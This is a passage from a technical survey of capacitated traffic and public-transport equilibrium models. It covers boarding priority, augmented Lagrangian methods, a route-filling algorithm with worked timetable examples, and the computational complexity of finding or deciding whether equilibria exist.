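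At the bridge, a driver who might come from either town can exchange a place for when she comes from B for one for when she comes from A, whereas a driver who knows that she comes from A has no places to exchange. If the first driver plans to take the bridge only when she comes from B, she expects to spend 3 hours (half of 4 plus half of 2). If she plans to take it only when she comes from A, she uses the bridge just as often and expects to spend 2.5 hours.

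Masuda and Shigemasa prove that the ex ante equilibria are exactly the solutions of the program. A plan multiplied by total demand is a flow. No feasible flow puts more load on a full edge than the edge already carries, so every feasible flow corresponds to a permitted change of plan. Conversely, a small enough step from $x$ towards any permitted plan stays within all capacities. A traveller can therefore improve her plan exactly when some feasible flow violates the VI.

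The interim version suits people who vary their route from day to day and care about the average. The ex ante version might suit a delivery driver who learns each morning where she starts, but not a commuter who already knows she starts from A. Yet the efficiency bound holds only for the ex ante version. If the alternative road from A takes $M$ hours, the assignment that fills the bridge with drivers from B takes $2 + M$ traveller-hours, against 5 for the other assignment, and it is an interim equilibrium however large $M$ is.

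Both versions also limit a traveller's use of a full edge to her present use. The traffic itself does not enforce this limit, since one more trip by a single traveller would not overfill the bridge. A booking system could enforce it, but it is unclear what would on an open road.

### Implausible equilibria under boarding priority

Feng and colleagues select in a different way, by asking which equilibria no sensible passenger would put up with. In their example of the five passengers who fill a connection, two more passengers have to wait for the next one, at a cost of 40 each. The five can leave home at three different times, and under the original definition each of these times gives an equilibrium:

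| The five leave home at | Cost for each of them | Total cost for all seven |
|---|---|---|
| 7:50 | 40 | 280 |
| 7:55 | 30 | 230 |
| 8:00 | 20 | 180 |

Leaving early gains the five nothing, and the refined definition rules it out by ignoring the edges that the old and new routes share. Formally, let $Q_{q \setminus p}(x)$ be the smallest available capacity among the boarding, dwelling and transfer edges that $q$ uses and $p$ does not. A feasible flow is a refined equilibrium if, for every commodity $i$ and all $p, q \in P_i$,

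$$x_{i,p} > 0 \text{ and } Q_{q \setminus p}(x) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \ell_p(x) \le \ell_q(x).$$

Every refined equilibrium is also an equilibrium in the original sense. To compute one, Feng and colleagues replace the value $v_{i,p}$ for each route with a value $v_e \ge 0$ for each of these edges. This value can be positive only if the edge has no available capacity. All used routes of a commodity must then have the same sum of cost and edge values, and no unused route may have a lower sum.

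In the example, the two passengers on the later connection use no edge with a positive value, so the common sum is 40. If the other five left at 7:55, the transfer edge would need a value of 10. The sum for leaving at 8:00, which uses the same transfer edge, would then be $20 + 10 = 30$, which is less than 40. Only the equilibrium in which the five leave at 8:00 remains, with a value of 20 on the transfer edge.

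This requires only that passengers notice that their place on the connection does not depend on when they left home. But it can leave more than one equilibrium, and it still allows the pointless detour through X when the passengers at Y exactly fill train A.

### Learning, and what real travellers do

Travellers might also settle on an equilibrium by trial and error. *Global stability of day-to-day dynamics for* (2023) models passengers who adjust their choices from one day to the next on a timetable network with boarding queues and first-come-first-served priority. It proves that this process converges to an equilibrium from any starting point, using a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls until the process stops. But the model has only one equilibrium, so the result supports using that equilibrium as a forecast but does not show how travellers would choose among several.

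In these examples, learning would probably remove some equilibria and leave others. If one of the five passengers who leave at 7:50 overslept by ten minutes, she would still catch both trains and would have little reason to get up early again. Flow F could unravel by chance in a similar way. But the drivers from B who fill the bridge would learn only that the bridge is faster. Feng and colleagues propose day-to-day models to test whether the implausible equilibria can persist, and Harks and colleagues also regard it as an open problem which equilibrium one would observe.

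There is little evidence from real travellers. Feng and colleagues cite a news report of commuters at Shahe, on the edge of Beijing, who wait up to 30 minutes to get into a train, and say that students at the University of Hong Kong often queue for the lifts for ten minutes or much longer. With 600 students, their model produces waits of 6 to 14 minutes for those who arrive on the 9:02 train, which they consider highly consistent with what happens there. This gives some support for modelling queues and priority, but we cannot infer from it which equilibrium people reach, because several equilibria can have queues of similar length.

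Passenger counts would distinguish more sharply between models. For 500 students, the refined model predicts about 93 bus passengers, while a model based on expected costs predicts about 72. The expected-cost model also predicts that some students will leave places free on a lift at 9:17 for people who arrived after them, and take a later lift. An observer at the lift doors could check whether anybody does that.

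## Computing an equilibrium

A variational equilibrium with separable costs can be computed by solving a convex program, and researchers have had good methods for that since the 1990s. Equilibria with boarding priority are harder to compute because there is no single function to minimise. Harks and co-authors have a fast exact algorithm for the case where all passengers share a destination. When destinations differ, the exact method is far too slow, and the faster methods may fail.

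### Adjusting the charges

When there are no capacities, planners minimise Beckmann's function with traffic assignment algorithms. Many of these keep a short list of routes for each commodity, shift flow towards the routes with lower costs, and add a new route whenever it has the lowest current cost. Planners usually add capacities by turning them into costs, so that the same algorithms still work.

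A penalty method charges $\rho$ hours for every unit by which an edge exceeds its capacity. In the two-road example, the fast road takes $1+x$ hours and holds one unit, and the slow one takes 4 hours. With the penalty, travellers join the fast road until

$$1 + x + \rho\,(x-1) = 4, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = 1 + \frac{2}{1+\rho}.$$

The load always stays above the capacity. Reducing the excess to 1 per cent requires $\rho = 199$. At that value, a tiny change in flow changes the travel times a great deal, which slows the assignment algorithm.

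The augmented Lagrangian method, which Larsson and Patriksson applied to this problem in 1995, avoids large penalties by remembering the charge from one round to the next. Each edge has a multiplier $\lambda_e$, initially zero. In each round, an ordinary assignment algorithm finds the Wardrop equilibrium for the edge costs

$$\ell_e(x_e) + \max\{0,\ \lambda_e + \rho\,(x_e - c_e)\},$$

with no capacities. The method then replaces $\lambda_e$ with $\max\{0,\ \lambda_e + \rho\,(x_e - c_e)\}$, which is exactly the charge that travellers have just paid. If an edge is still too full, its multiplier rises. If it has free space, the multiplier falls, but never below zero.

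With $\rho = 9$ on the two roads, solving $1 + x + 9(x-1) = 4$ in the first round gives a load of 1.2, and the multiplier becomes $9 \times 0.2 = 1.8$ hours. In the second round, the load is 1.02 and the multiplier becomes 1.98 hours. The error shrinks by a factor of $1+\rho = 10$ each round, so the load approaches 1 and the multiplier approaches 2 hours without increasing $\rho$.

One could instead set a fixed toll in each round and raise it wherever traffic exceeds the capacity. This is closer to what a road authority could do, but it works badly if travel times are constant. Suppose the fast road always takes 2 hours. At any toll below 2 hours everybody uses it, and at any toll above 2 hours nobody does, so the load jumps between 2 and 0 and never settles at 1. The augmented Lagrangian avoids this by making the cost rise with the load even when travel times are constant. With $\rho = 4$,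 the first round gives a load of 1.5 and a multiplier of 2, and the second gives a load of 1.

Nie, Zhang and Lee (2004) studied methods of this kind alongside penalties that keep the load below capacity from the start, like the barrier term in the first example. The multiplier approach is still used, for example by Feng and colleagues to find a starting point for their priority model. They name two solvers, ALM-GP and ALM-Greedy, that combine multiplier updates with a route-based assignment algorithm.

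In a timetable network with constant travel times, Beckmann's program is a linear program. But in its solution, the passengers boarding at Y get the seats on train A, which runs from X through Y to Z, so computing an equilibrium under boarding priority requires a different algorithm.

### Filling a timetable one route at a time

Suppose all passengers have the same origin, destination and start time. They then all want the earliest possible arrival, and any of them can take any place. Harks and colleagues compute a boarding-priority equilibrium for this case by filling routes in order of arrival time:

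1. Find the earliest arrival at the destination that passengers can still reach on edges with free places.
2. Trace a route backwards from that arrival. Wherever the route leaves a stop in a vehicle, let the passengers already be on board if they can still get on at an earlier stop. Otherwise, let them board here.
3. Send passengers along this route until an edge is full or everybody has a route.
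4. Delete the full edge and repeat.

The outside option is simply one more route, with unlimited room and a late arrival.

An example illustrates the second step. At 8:00, 200 passengers at S want to travel to R. If they can't get there by public transport, they share taxis that arrive at 9:30.

| Service | Timetable | Places |
|---|---|---|
| Bus 1 | S 8:00, M 8:10 | 60 |
| Bus 2 | S 8:05, N 8:25 | 100 |
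| Express | M 8:15, N 8:30, R 8:50 | 100 |
| Slow train | N 8:35, R 9:10 | 80 |

The earliest arrival is 8:50, on the express. Tracing back from R, the algorithm reaches N, where passengers could either board the express or already be on it. The algorithm chooses to have them already on it, because they can still get to M by bus 1.

| Round | Route | Passengers | Arrival | Edge that fills up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
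| 1 | Bus 1, express from M | 60 | 8:50 | Bus 1 |
| 2 | Bus 2, express from N | 40 | 8:50 | Express from N to R |
| 3 | Bus 2, slow train | 60 | 9:10 | Bus 2 |
| 4 | Taxi | 40 | 9:30 | None |

In the second round nobody else can reach M, so passengers board the express at N. The result is an equilibrium. Passengers on the slow train would prefer the express, but it is full at N, and bus 1 is full too. Passengers in taxis cannot board either bus.

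Without the preference for staying on board, the first round could send 100 passengers by bus 2 to the express at N. That would fill bus 2 and the last stretch of the express. Because the algorithm then deletes that stretch, the next 60 passengers would take bus 1 to M and the express to N, then change to the slow train. But these 60 are already on the express when it reaches N, so they would stay on it and arrive 20 minutes earlier, and 60 of the passengers waiting at N would be left behind.

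The same reasoning proves that the algorithm is correct. Suppose that in the final flow some passengers on a route $p$ have a faster available alternative $r$. Since $p$ was the fastest route left when the algorithm chose it, $r$ already contained a deleted edge. Let $e$ be the first such edge on $r$. Route $p$ does not use $e$.

- If $r$ boards a vehicle at the start of $e$, the vehicle is full there, and passengers who leave $p$ free no places on it. Route $r$ is then not available, a contradiction.
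- Otherwise $r$ reaches $e$ by staying on board from the previous stretch $e'$ of the same vehicle. Passengers could still reach $e'$, and it had free places. The vehicle has the same capacity on both stretches, so some of the passengers on $e$ must have boarded between them. But deleting edges never makes a stretch easier to reach, so passengers could also reach $e'$ when the algorithm assigned those boardings. By its own rule it would have kept them on board from $e'$ instead, again a contradiction.

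Every round except the last deletes at least one edge, so the number of rounds is at most one more than the number of edges. Each round searches the network once, which takes time proportional to the number of edges. The total time is therefore at most quadratic in the number of edges.

The algorithm also works for groups that have different origins and start times but share a destination, because they all still prefer the earliest arrival there. Tracing back from the destination leads to the origin of some group that still has unassigned passengers, and a group drops out once all its passengers have routes. The proof is the same, with a few more rounds for the groups that drop out. The route traced back from Z along train A stays on the train at Y and ends at X, so the passengers from X fill the train, as they do in the boarding-priority equilibrium.

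With several destinations, there is no common order of arrival in which to fill the routes. A group that gets a fast connection may take places from a second group, which would otherwise have taken places from a third, so it is not clear whose routes to fill first.

### Guessing which edges are full

For the general case, Harks and colleagues give an exact method. It uses the fact that if we know which driving edges are full, we also know which switches are possible, and the rest of the problem is linear.

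Let $S$ be a guess at the set of full driving edges. Under this guess, a route $q$ is an available alternative to $p$ unless $q$ boards a vehicle at the start of an edge in $S$ that $p$ does not use. A route is forbidden if it has a faster available alternative. The method then looks for a flow that serves all demand and satisfies

$$x_{i,p} = 0 \text{ for every forbidden route}, \qquad x_e = c_e \text{ for } e \in S, \qquad x_e \le c_e \text{ for } e \notin S.$$

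These are linear constraints, so a linear programming solver can find a solution or show that there is none.

Any solution is an equilibrium, even if some edges outside $S$ are also full. Travellers then have fewer alternatives than the guess assumed, so the method rules out more routes than necessary. Conversely, every equilibrium satisfies the constraints for its own set of full edges. Since an equilibrium exists, at least one guess succeeds.

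For train A, there are only four guesses:

| Edges guessed to be full | Forbidden routes | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | The other services of both groups | None, since two units would ride from Y to Z |
| X–Y | The other service of the Y group | None, for the same reason |
| Y–Z | The other service of the X group | X group on train A, Y group elsewhere |
| X–Y and Y–Z | None | X group on train A, Y group elsewhere |

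The third guess is wrong about the edge from X to Y, which is full, but still gives the equilibrium.

With $m$ driving edges, there are $2^m$ guesses. The Hamburg network that Harks and colleagues use for their tests has 1,512 vehicles, so even if each made only one trip between two stations, there would be about $10^{455}$ guesses. The linear program also has a variable for every route, and the number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The method proves that an exact equilibrium can always be computed in finite time, but it is far too slow for a real timetable.

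### Moving passengers who can do better

The heuristic of Harks and co-authors is based on the quasi-variational inequality (QVI), which holds when no small permitted switch leads to a faster route. The heuristic starts with a feasible flow, looks for a switch that violates this condition, and moves passengers to the faster route. If they fill a vehicle that others were going to board later, some of those others lose their places and need another route, which may trigger further switches. When no improving switch is left, the flow satisfies the QVI and is an exact equilibrium.

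The heuristic may cycle without ever reaching an equilibrium, and Harks and colleagues give two examples in which it does. A cycle can arise when three groups displace each other in turn. Suppose there are three trains, each with room for one unit, and three groups of one unit each. Every group has a fast connection that uses two of the trains, and a slower direct service with plenty of room.

| Train | On board from the first stop | Boards at the second stop |
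|---|---|---|
| Red | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Blue | Group 2 | Group 3 |
| Green | Group 3 | Group 1 |

The trains run one after the other, so group 1, for instance, rides the red train and later changes to the green one. Everybody starts on the slower services, and whole groups move whenever they can gain:

1. Group 1 moves to its fast connection on the red and green trains.
2. Group 2 cannot board the red train. Group 3 finds room on the blue train and gets on the green train ahead of group 1, which has to return to its slower service.
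3. The red train is now empty, so group 2 boards it and gets on the blue train ahead of group 3, which also returns to its slower service.
4. The green train is now empty, so group 1 moves back to its fast connection and gets on the red train ahead of group 2.

Only group 1 now has its fast connection, exactly as after the first move, and the cycle repeats.

The example has exactly one equilibrium, in which half of each group uses its fast connection. Every train is then full on its second stretch, so nobody else can board there. Moving whole groups never reaches it. The flow would settle at this equilibrium if each group went only part of the way towards filling the places left by the group ahead of it, and these steps gradually became smaller.

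In tests on real networks, the heuristic did much better than these examples suggest. Harks and colleagues ran it on the Hamburg S-Bahn, a suburban railway with 68 stations, 1,512 vehicles and 750,000 passengers, and on Swiss long-distance trains. At normal demand, it found an equilibrium in under 30 seconds. Higher demand required many more iterations. One Hamburg run took 1,015 iterations, while another, at 2.5 times normal demand, took 10,280,576. This is plausible because when more trains are full, each switch displaces more passengers, who then have to look for places elsewhere.

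These tests also give some idea of how inefficient boarding priority is in practice. The mean travel time was at most 3.3 per cent above the optimum in Hamburg and 7.4 per cent above it in Switzerland. The heuristic finds only one equilibrium in each run, so there may be others with longer travel times. But the results show nothing like the unbounded losses of the worst-case examples. Frequent service limits how much time passengers can lose by failing to get a place on a train.

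### Searching for priority values

The heuristic assumes that passengers have fixed start times and care only about travel time. The priority model of Feng and colleagues needs neither assumption. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Departure time choice user equilibrium for public transport demand management*, also let passengers choose their departure times and impose hard train capacities. They formulate the problem as a nonlinear program that minimises a system gap, which measures how far passengers are from equilibrium.

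Feng and colleagues also minimise such a measure. In their refined model, every boarding, dwelling and transfer edge has a value $v_e$, which is zero unless the available capacity $q_e$ is zero. The task is to find these values, since if they were known, the rest would be an ordinary assignment problem with the values added to the costs.

To measure the error, Feng and colleagues use the Fischer-Burmeister function

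$$\varphi(a,b) = \sqrt{a^2 + b^2} - (a+b),$$

which is zero exactly when neither number is negative and at least one of them is zero. They minimise the sum of its squares over all these edges,

$$\Psi = \sum_e \varphi(v_e, q_e)^2 .$$

If $\Psi$ reaches zero and the flow is an equilibrium of the assignment problem for the current values, then the flow is also an equilibrium of the priority model.

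Their first method, which they call implicit, treats the flow as a function of the values. In each step it solves the assignment problem, estimates how the flow would respond to a small change in each value, and calculates the gradient of $\Psi$. It then moves the values in the direction that lowers $\Psi$ fastest, setting any negative ones to zero. It tries a full step first, then keeps halving the step until $\Psi$ falls by enough.

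This requires the values to determine the edge loads, but they may not when costs are constant. Suppose that only 0.6 units of passengers start from X on train A, which leaves room for 0.4 units from Y. A passenger from Y who misses the train loses two hours. If the value of the boarding edge at Y is just below 2 hours, the whole unit from Y boards and the train is 0.6 units over capacity. If the value is just above 2 hours, nobody boards and 0.4 units of capacity are unused. The contribution to $\Psi$ is about 0.47 in the first case and 0.13 in the second. It is zero only if the value is exactly 2 hours and 0.4 units board, but at that value passengers are indifferent, so any number of them boarding is consistent with the assignment problem.

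For such cases, Feng and colleagues use a second method, which treats the flows, the lowest costs and the values as unknowns in one large problem. They write the equilibrium conditions of the assignment problem as inequality constraints and minimise $\Psi$ by sequential quadratic programming, a general method that solves a series of simpler approximations.

Both methods can start from a solution of the problem with ordinary capacities. If an edge has no available capacity, its initial value is the multiplier of the driving edge that follows it. These multipliers do not account for priority, but they show where places are scarce.

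Attaching values to edges also removes the need to list every route in advance. The original model of Nguyen and co-authors requires such a list because availability is a property of whole routes. In the refined model, the assignment algorithm can add routes as it runs by searching for the route with the lowest sum of cost and edge values.

Feng and colleagues used the second method on the benchmark with four groups of ten passengers, which Nguyen and co-authors had solved only approximately. Starting from that approximation, the method reached an error of $\Psi = 6.55 \times 10^{-6}$ after 55 iterations and about 0.11 seconds. In the approximation, one group has 6.236 passengers on its lowest-cost route and 3.764 on its highest-cost route, while the exact solution has 5 on each.

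The implicit method solved the Hong Kong student example and a larger test based on Sioux Falls. In the student example, crowding adds to costs only once a vehicle is more than 80 per cent full, so loads below that level may not be unique, but the method still found a solution. The Sioux Falls network has 24 stops, 10 lines with 113 vehicle runs, and 2,200 passengers. Its timetable network has 1,525 nodes and 12,951 edges.

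| Error $\Psi$ below | Iterations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 34 | 15 seconds |
| 100 | 1,116 | 7 minutes |
| 10 | 3,560 | 22 minutes |
| 1 | 8,276 | 55 minutes |

The initial error was about 10 million, so the method progresses quickly at first and then slows down. With so many edges, even an error below 1 does not guarantee that every passenger is on her best available route. When both arguments of $\varphi$ are positive, it roughly measures the smaller one, so it can be small even when an edge with many free places still has a positive value. In the final Sioux Falls solution, some passengers could reduce their cost by 0.97, about the cost of a minute of travel, by switching to a route with room for more than 100 people. The solution is accurate enough for most planning purposes, since few people would notice such a difference.

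Feng and colleagues also tried to solve a model based on expected costs with the method of successive averages, a common choice for such models. In round $k$, the method moves a fraction $1/(k+1)$ of each group to the option with the lowest expected cost for that group. They measured convergence by the relative gap, the share of total cost that would disappear if everybody had the lowest current cost. For 500 Hong Kong students, the gap fell below $10^{-5}$, but for 600 or 700 it never fell below 1 per cent.

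On the Sioux Falls network, the relative gap was still 1.4 per cent after an hour. A gap this small can be misleading, because the average hides large differences. For one origin and destination, about 87 passengers had an expected cost of 73 while 12 others had an expected cost of 130. The comparison does not show that expected-cost models are inherently harder to solve, since successive averages is a crude method and a better one might do well.

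The more serious limitation of both methods by Feng and co-authors is that $\Psi$ is not convex, so a descent method can stop where the error is not zero but no small change reduces it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a global minimum and that their methods cannot yet handle very large networks. A failure is easy to recognise, though, because $\Psi$ stays well above zero, and a planner can then try again from another starting point.

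## When computing or deciding is hard

The exact method for timetables with several destinations may be slow because nobody has found a faster one, or because every exact method has to be slow. Complexity theory helps to tell these cases apart. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. A problem is hard if an efficient algorithm for it would also give efficient algorithms for a large class of other problems, for which researchers have found none despite decades of work. With hard capacities, the difficulty depends on whether the task is to check a given flow, find an equilibrium where one must exist, or decide whether one exists.

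### Checking a given flow

Checking is easy for edge capacities and separable costs. A feasible flow is a capacitated user equilibrium if no used route $p$ has a faster alternative with room on every edge outside $p$. To test this, take each commodity and each route $p$ that it uses:

1. Delete every full edge that is not on $p$.
2. Find the shortest route in the remaining network at the current edge costs.
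3. Compare its cost with the cost of $p$.

If the search ever finds a faster route, the flow is not an equilibrium. The test takes one shortest-path search for each used route.

Flow F of the four-route network passes. The test for the outside option deletes both full edges, which leaves no other route, and the test for the long route finds no faster route.

For boarding priority, only the deletion step changes. It removes a boarding edge if the vehicle is full when it leaves that stop, unless $p$ already uses the same driving edge. If the passengers from Y occupy train A, the boarding edge at X stays, so the search finds a faster trip for the passengers from X and the flow fails the check.

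A variational equilibrium takes more work to check, because the whole population may move at once. The check fixes the costs at their current values and minimises total cost over all feasible flows. This is a linear program, so the check is still efficient.

Testing whether a flow is a capacitated user equilibrium requires the route flow, because the edge loads alone may not determine the answer. Suppose two units of travellers make a trip in two stages. Each stage has a fast road that takes 1 hour and holds one unit, and a slow road that takes 3 hours and has no limit. A direct road for the whole trip takes 5 hours. Let one unit travel on each of the four stage roads. Different route flows can produce these same loads. If every traveller takes one fast road and one slow one, all trips take 4 hours and nobody can switch to a second fast road because both are full, so the flow is an equilibrium.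 If the same people take both fast roads, the others need 6 hours and would switch to the direct road, so the flow is not an equilibrium.

### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

With separable costs and edge capacities, an equilibrium exists exactly when a feasible flow does, which a linear program can check. For timetables, however, Harks and colleagues prove in the October 2025 revision of their paper that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-hard if there are many commodities and passengers can choose when to depart.

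NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check efficiently. A standard example is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a given logical formula, where the satisfying values are the proof. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has an efficient algorithm.

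The existence question is also in NP, at least with constant travel times and finitely many departure times. If an equilibrium exists, the exact method sets up linear constraints for its set of full driving edges, and every solution of these constraints is an equilibrium. A linear system with a nonnegative solution also has one with no more positive variables than constraints, and here there is one constraint for each driving edge and each commodity. Some equilibrium therefore uses few enough routes to be written down briefly and checked with the searches above. Together with the hardness theorem, this makes the existence question NP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in NP.

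Harks and colleagues also give an exponential-time algorithm that finds an equilibrium or reports that none exists. As with fixed start times, it is enough to guess which edges are full, because no equilibrium exists if every guess fails.

A network without an equilibrium is a natural building block for a hardness proof. In the example of Nguyen and colleagues, the 21 passengers have no equilibrium if someone who boards early can reuse her own place. We can add a van that also leaves at 8:45, has one place and costs 30, as much as the best route.

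- If the place is free, one passenger takes the van and the other 20 transfer to line 2. Everybody has the lowest possible cost, so this is an equilibrium.
- If passengers from another group have already filled the van, the 21 are back in their original situation, and the whole network has no equilibrium.

The network has an equilibrium only if the other group leaves the whole place free. If that group takes any part of it, more than 20 units of passengers compete for the 20 places on line 2.

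To encode a formula, one could let the stable choices of other groups represent true and false values, and attach one such set of 21 passengers to each condition in the formula. If a place became free for each set exactly when its condition held, the network would have an equilibrium exactly when the formula was satisfiable. The difficult part is designing the other groups so that each settles on true or false rather than a mixture.

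Passengers with fixed start times and outside options always have an equilibrium, so no such device can exist for them. The device also depends on how the model treats the freed place. Under the rule of Feng and colleagues, the 21 passengers have an equilibrium whether or not the van is full, and so does every network in which each group has an outside option. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists can therefore be NP-hard in one model of a timetable, while in another model of the same timetable the answer is always "yes".

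A similar result holds for games without capacities in which the players are indivisible. *Complexity of pure nash equilibria in player-specific network congestion games* studies networks where the same road can delay players by different amounts. An equilibrium in which no player randomises may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-complete, even with only two players. If the size of the network is fixed, an efficient algorithm can decide whether one exists. For timetables, existence can also be decided efficiently if the number of driving edges is fixed, because there is then only a fixed number of guesses to check.

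### Finding an equilibrium that must exist

NP-hardness is the wrong notion of difficulty for a problem that always has a solution, such as finding an equilibrium in a network where one must exist. If this problem were NP-hard, an efficient procedure could decide whether a formula is satisfiable, given the equilibria of a few such networks. For an unsatisfiable formula, these networks and their equilibria would form a short proof of unsatisfiability, since anybody could check the equilibria and repeat the remaining steps. Researchers strongly doubt that all unsatisfiable formulas have short proofs, so they do not expect such a problem to be NP-hard.

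The usual notion of hardness for such problems is PPAD-hardness. PPAD is the class of problems that can be translated into the following task on a directed graph. Each node has at most one incoming and one outgoing edge, so the graph consists of separate paths and cycles. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end, of the same path or a different one. Another end must exist because the path has to stop somewhere. But following the path may take far too long, because the graph can have exponentially many nodes and is described only by a rule that computes the neighbours of any given node. PPAD includes the search for approximate Brouwer fixed points.

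*Carbon Pricing in Traffic Networks* contains a short proof that finding a Wardrop equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even if travel times are linear and the network has only two nodes. The proof reduces from computing a Nash equilibrium in two-player games, which Chen and others had shown is as hard as any problem in PPAD.

In such a game, each player has $n$ strategies. If player 1 chooses $k$ and player 2 chooses $l$, their costs are $A_{kl}$ and $B_{kl}$. The players may randomise, with probabilities $x_k$ and $y_l$. The corresponding network has $n$ parallel roads and two groups of one unit each. Let $x_k$ be the share of group 1 on road $k$ and $y_l$ the share of group 2 on road $l$, and define the travel times of the two groups as

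$$\tau_{1,k}(x,y) = \sum_{l=1}^{n} A_{kl}\, y_l, \qquad \tau_{2,l}(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} B_{kl}\, x_k .$$

The travel time of group 1 on road $k$ equals the expected cost of strategy $k$ to player 1, and likewise for group 2. The Nash condition that each player uses only strategies with the lowest expected cost is therefore the same as the Wardrop condition that each group uses only its fastest roads. An algorithm that finds the Wardrop equilibrium also finds a Nash equilibrium of the game.

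The proof in the paper uses the variational inequality (VI), which for this network is

$$(x - x^*)^\top A\, y^* + (x^*)^\top B\,(y - y^*) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } x, y .$$

Setting $y = y^*$ gives the Nash condition for player 1, and setting $x = x^*$ gives the one for player 2. Conversely, if both conditions hold, both terms are nonnegative.

For example, suppose there are two roads. Group 1's travel time on a road, in hours, equals the number of units of group 2 on that road, while group 2's equals the number of units of group 1 on the other road. Group 1 therefore wants to avoid group 2, and group 2 wants to follow group 1. If group 2 gathers on one road, group 1 moves to the other and group 2 follows. In the only equilibrium, each group splits evenly between the two roads.

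That example is easy to solve because the interests of the groups are exactly opposed. Its costs are monotone, and a linear program finds the equilibrium. In the hard cases, the groups' interests partly conflict and partly agree.

This hardness does not come from capacities, since the construction works without them. The construction also applies to most of the definitions for interacting costs. Each group's travel times depend only on the other group, so switching routes does not change the travel time on either route for those who switch. Single travellers, small groups and large groups therefore all face the same comparison, and the definitions of Wardrop, Smith, Heydecker, and Bernstein and Smith agree.

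In this network, the two groups can have different travel times on the same road, but this is not essential. If each group has its own $n$ roads, every road has a single travel time, which depends on the loads of the other group's roads. Klimm and Warode had already proved that the problem is PPAD-hard even if each road's travel time depends only on its own load, as long as travel times can differ between commodities. Their proof uses affine travel times but needs more complicated networks. So when delays differ between players, computing an equilibrium is PPAD-hard for a continuum of travellers, where one must exist. With indivisible players, an equilibrium may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-complete.

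These are worst cases, and in the network of parallel roads, unlike in ordinary traffic, no group slows itself down at all. If each group's own congestion is strong enough compared with the effect of the other group, the costs become strictly monotone and standard methods for variational inequalities work. As far as anyone knows, the results rule out an efficient method for all interacting costs, but they do not rule out one for the costs a transport planner is likely to meet.

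### Finding the charges

The same hardness arises with charges that enforce capacities. *Carbon Pricing in Traffic Networks* proves that, for continuous travel times and any limits that some flow can meet, there are charges under which at least one Wardrop equilibrium respects the limits. The result assumes that each trip's use of a limited resource does not depend on the traffic, which is true of ordinary edge capacities. The proof uses Kakutani's theorem and gives no practical way to calculate the charges. No efficient method can find both the charges and such an equilibrium in general unless PPAD problems can be solved efficiently, because when capacities are too large to matter, the task includes finding an ordinary Wardrop equilibrium.

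With separable costs, solving Beckmann's program gives the charges as multipliers. With a single limit, such as a cap on total emissions or on the load of one road, binary search can also find the price, computing an equilibrium at each step. This works if costs are continuous, strictly increasing and piecewise linear, because total use of the limited resource then never rises with its price. The paper proves a lower bound on the length of the price intervals over which the equilibrium changes linearly, so the search can find the lowest sufficient price exactly in polynomial time.

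Computing the equilibrium for every possible price can take much longer than computing it for one price. With a toll of $\lambda$ hours on the fast road of the two-road example, the road's load is 2 for tolls up to 1 hour, $3 - \lambda$ for tolls between 1 and 3 hours, and 0 for higher tolls. This curve has three pieces, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network. A planner who needs only one toll can search for it without computing every piece. This search can fail if a trip's use of the resource depends on traffic, because raising the price may then increase total use in a network like Braess's.

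### What moving sets add

The hardness results also apply to quasi-variational inequalities (QVIs), in which the set of permitted moves depends on the current flow. A fixed set is a special case, so solving a QVI is PPAD-hard in general, even under the conditions of Kakutani's theorem. But this hardness comes from interacting costs, and travel times in a timetable are constant, so it does not show how hard it is to find a boarding-priority equilibrium.

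If passengers can choose when to depart and costs are constant, the equilibria are exactly the solutions of the QVI built from single switches, so deciding whether such a QVI has a solution is NP-hard. The VI with the same costs and a fixed set is a linear program, so the moving set alone makes a large difference. But the fact that a model leads to a QVI is little guide to how hard it is. The QVI for ordinary edge capacities and separable costs is easy to solve, because every solution of Beckmann's program also solves it.

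### Unsettled cases

For passengers with several destinations and fixed start times, an equilibrium exists and can be checked efficiently, but nobody knows whether it can be found efficiently. An NP-hardness result would be surprising, for the reason given above. Proving PPAD-hardness seems possible, since the existence proof takes a limit of Brouwer fixed points, but the known reductions do not help because they require travel times that depend on traffic.

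In a periodic timetable, a line that runs every ten minutes for a day has 144 departures, but its description needs only a first departure, an interval and a number of repetitions. Increasing the number of repetitions from 144 to 144,000 adds three digits to the description and makes the network a thousand times larger. An algorithm whose running time is quadratic in the size of the network can therefore take time exponential in the length of the description. It is an open question whether an algorithm can work directly with the short description. This matters little for a single day's timetable, because the full network fits easily in a computer's memory.

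The table summarises the main cases, assuming that every group has an outside option in the timetable models.

| Model | Does an equilibrium exist? | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Edge capacities, separable costs | Whenever a feasible flow exists | Convex program |
| Variational equilibrium, continuous interacting costs | Whenever a feasible flow exists | Finding one is PPAD-hard, even without capacities |
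| Boarding priority, one destination, fixed start times | Always | Quadratic time in the size of the network |
| Boarding priority, several destinations, fixed start times | Always | Exponential-time method; efficient method **open** |
| Boarding priority, many commodities, choice of departure time | Not always | Deciding existence is NP-hard; exponential-time method |
| Refined priority model of Feng and colleagues | Always | Descent methods without a guarantee of success |
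| Periodic timetable in compact form, fixed start times | Always | Efficient method in the length of the description **open** |
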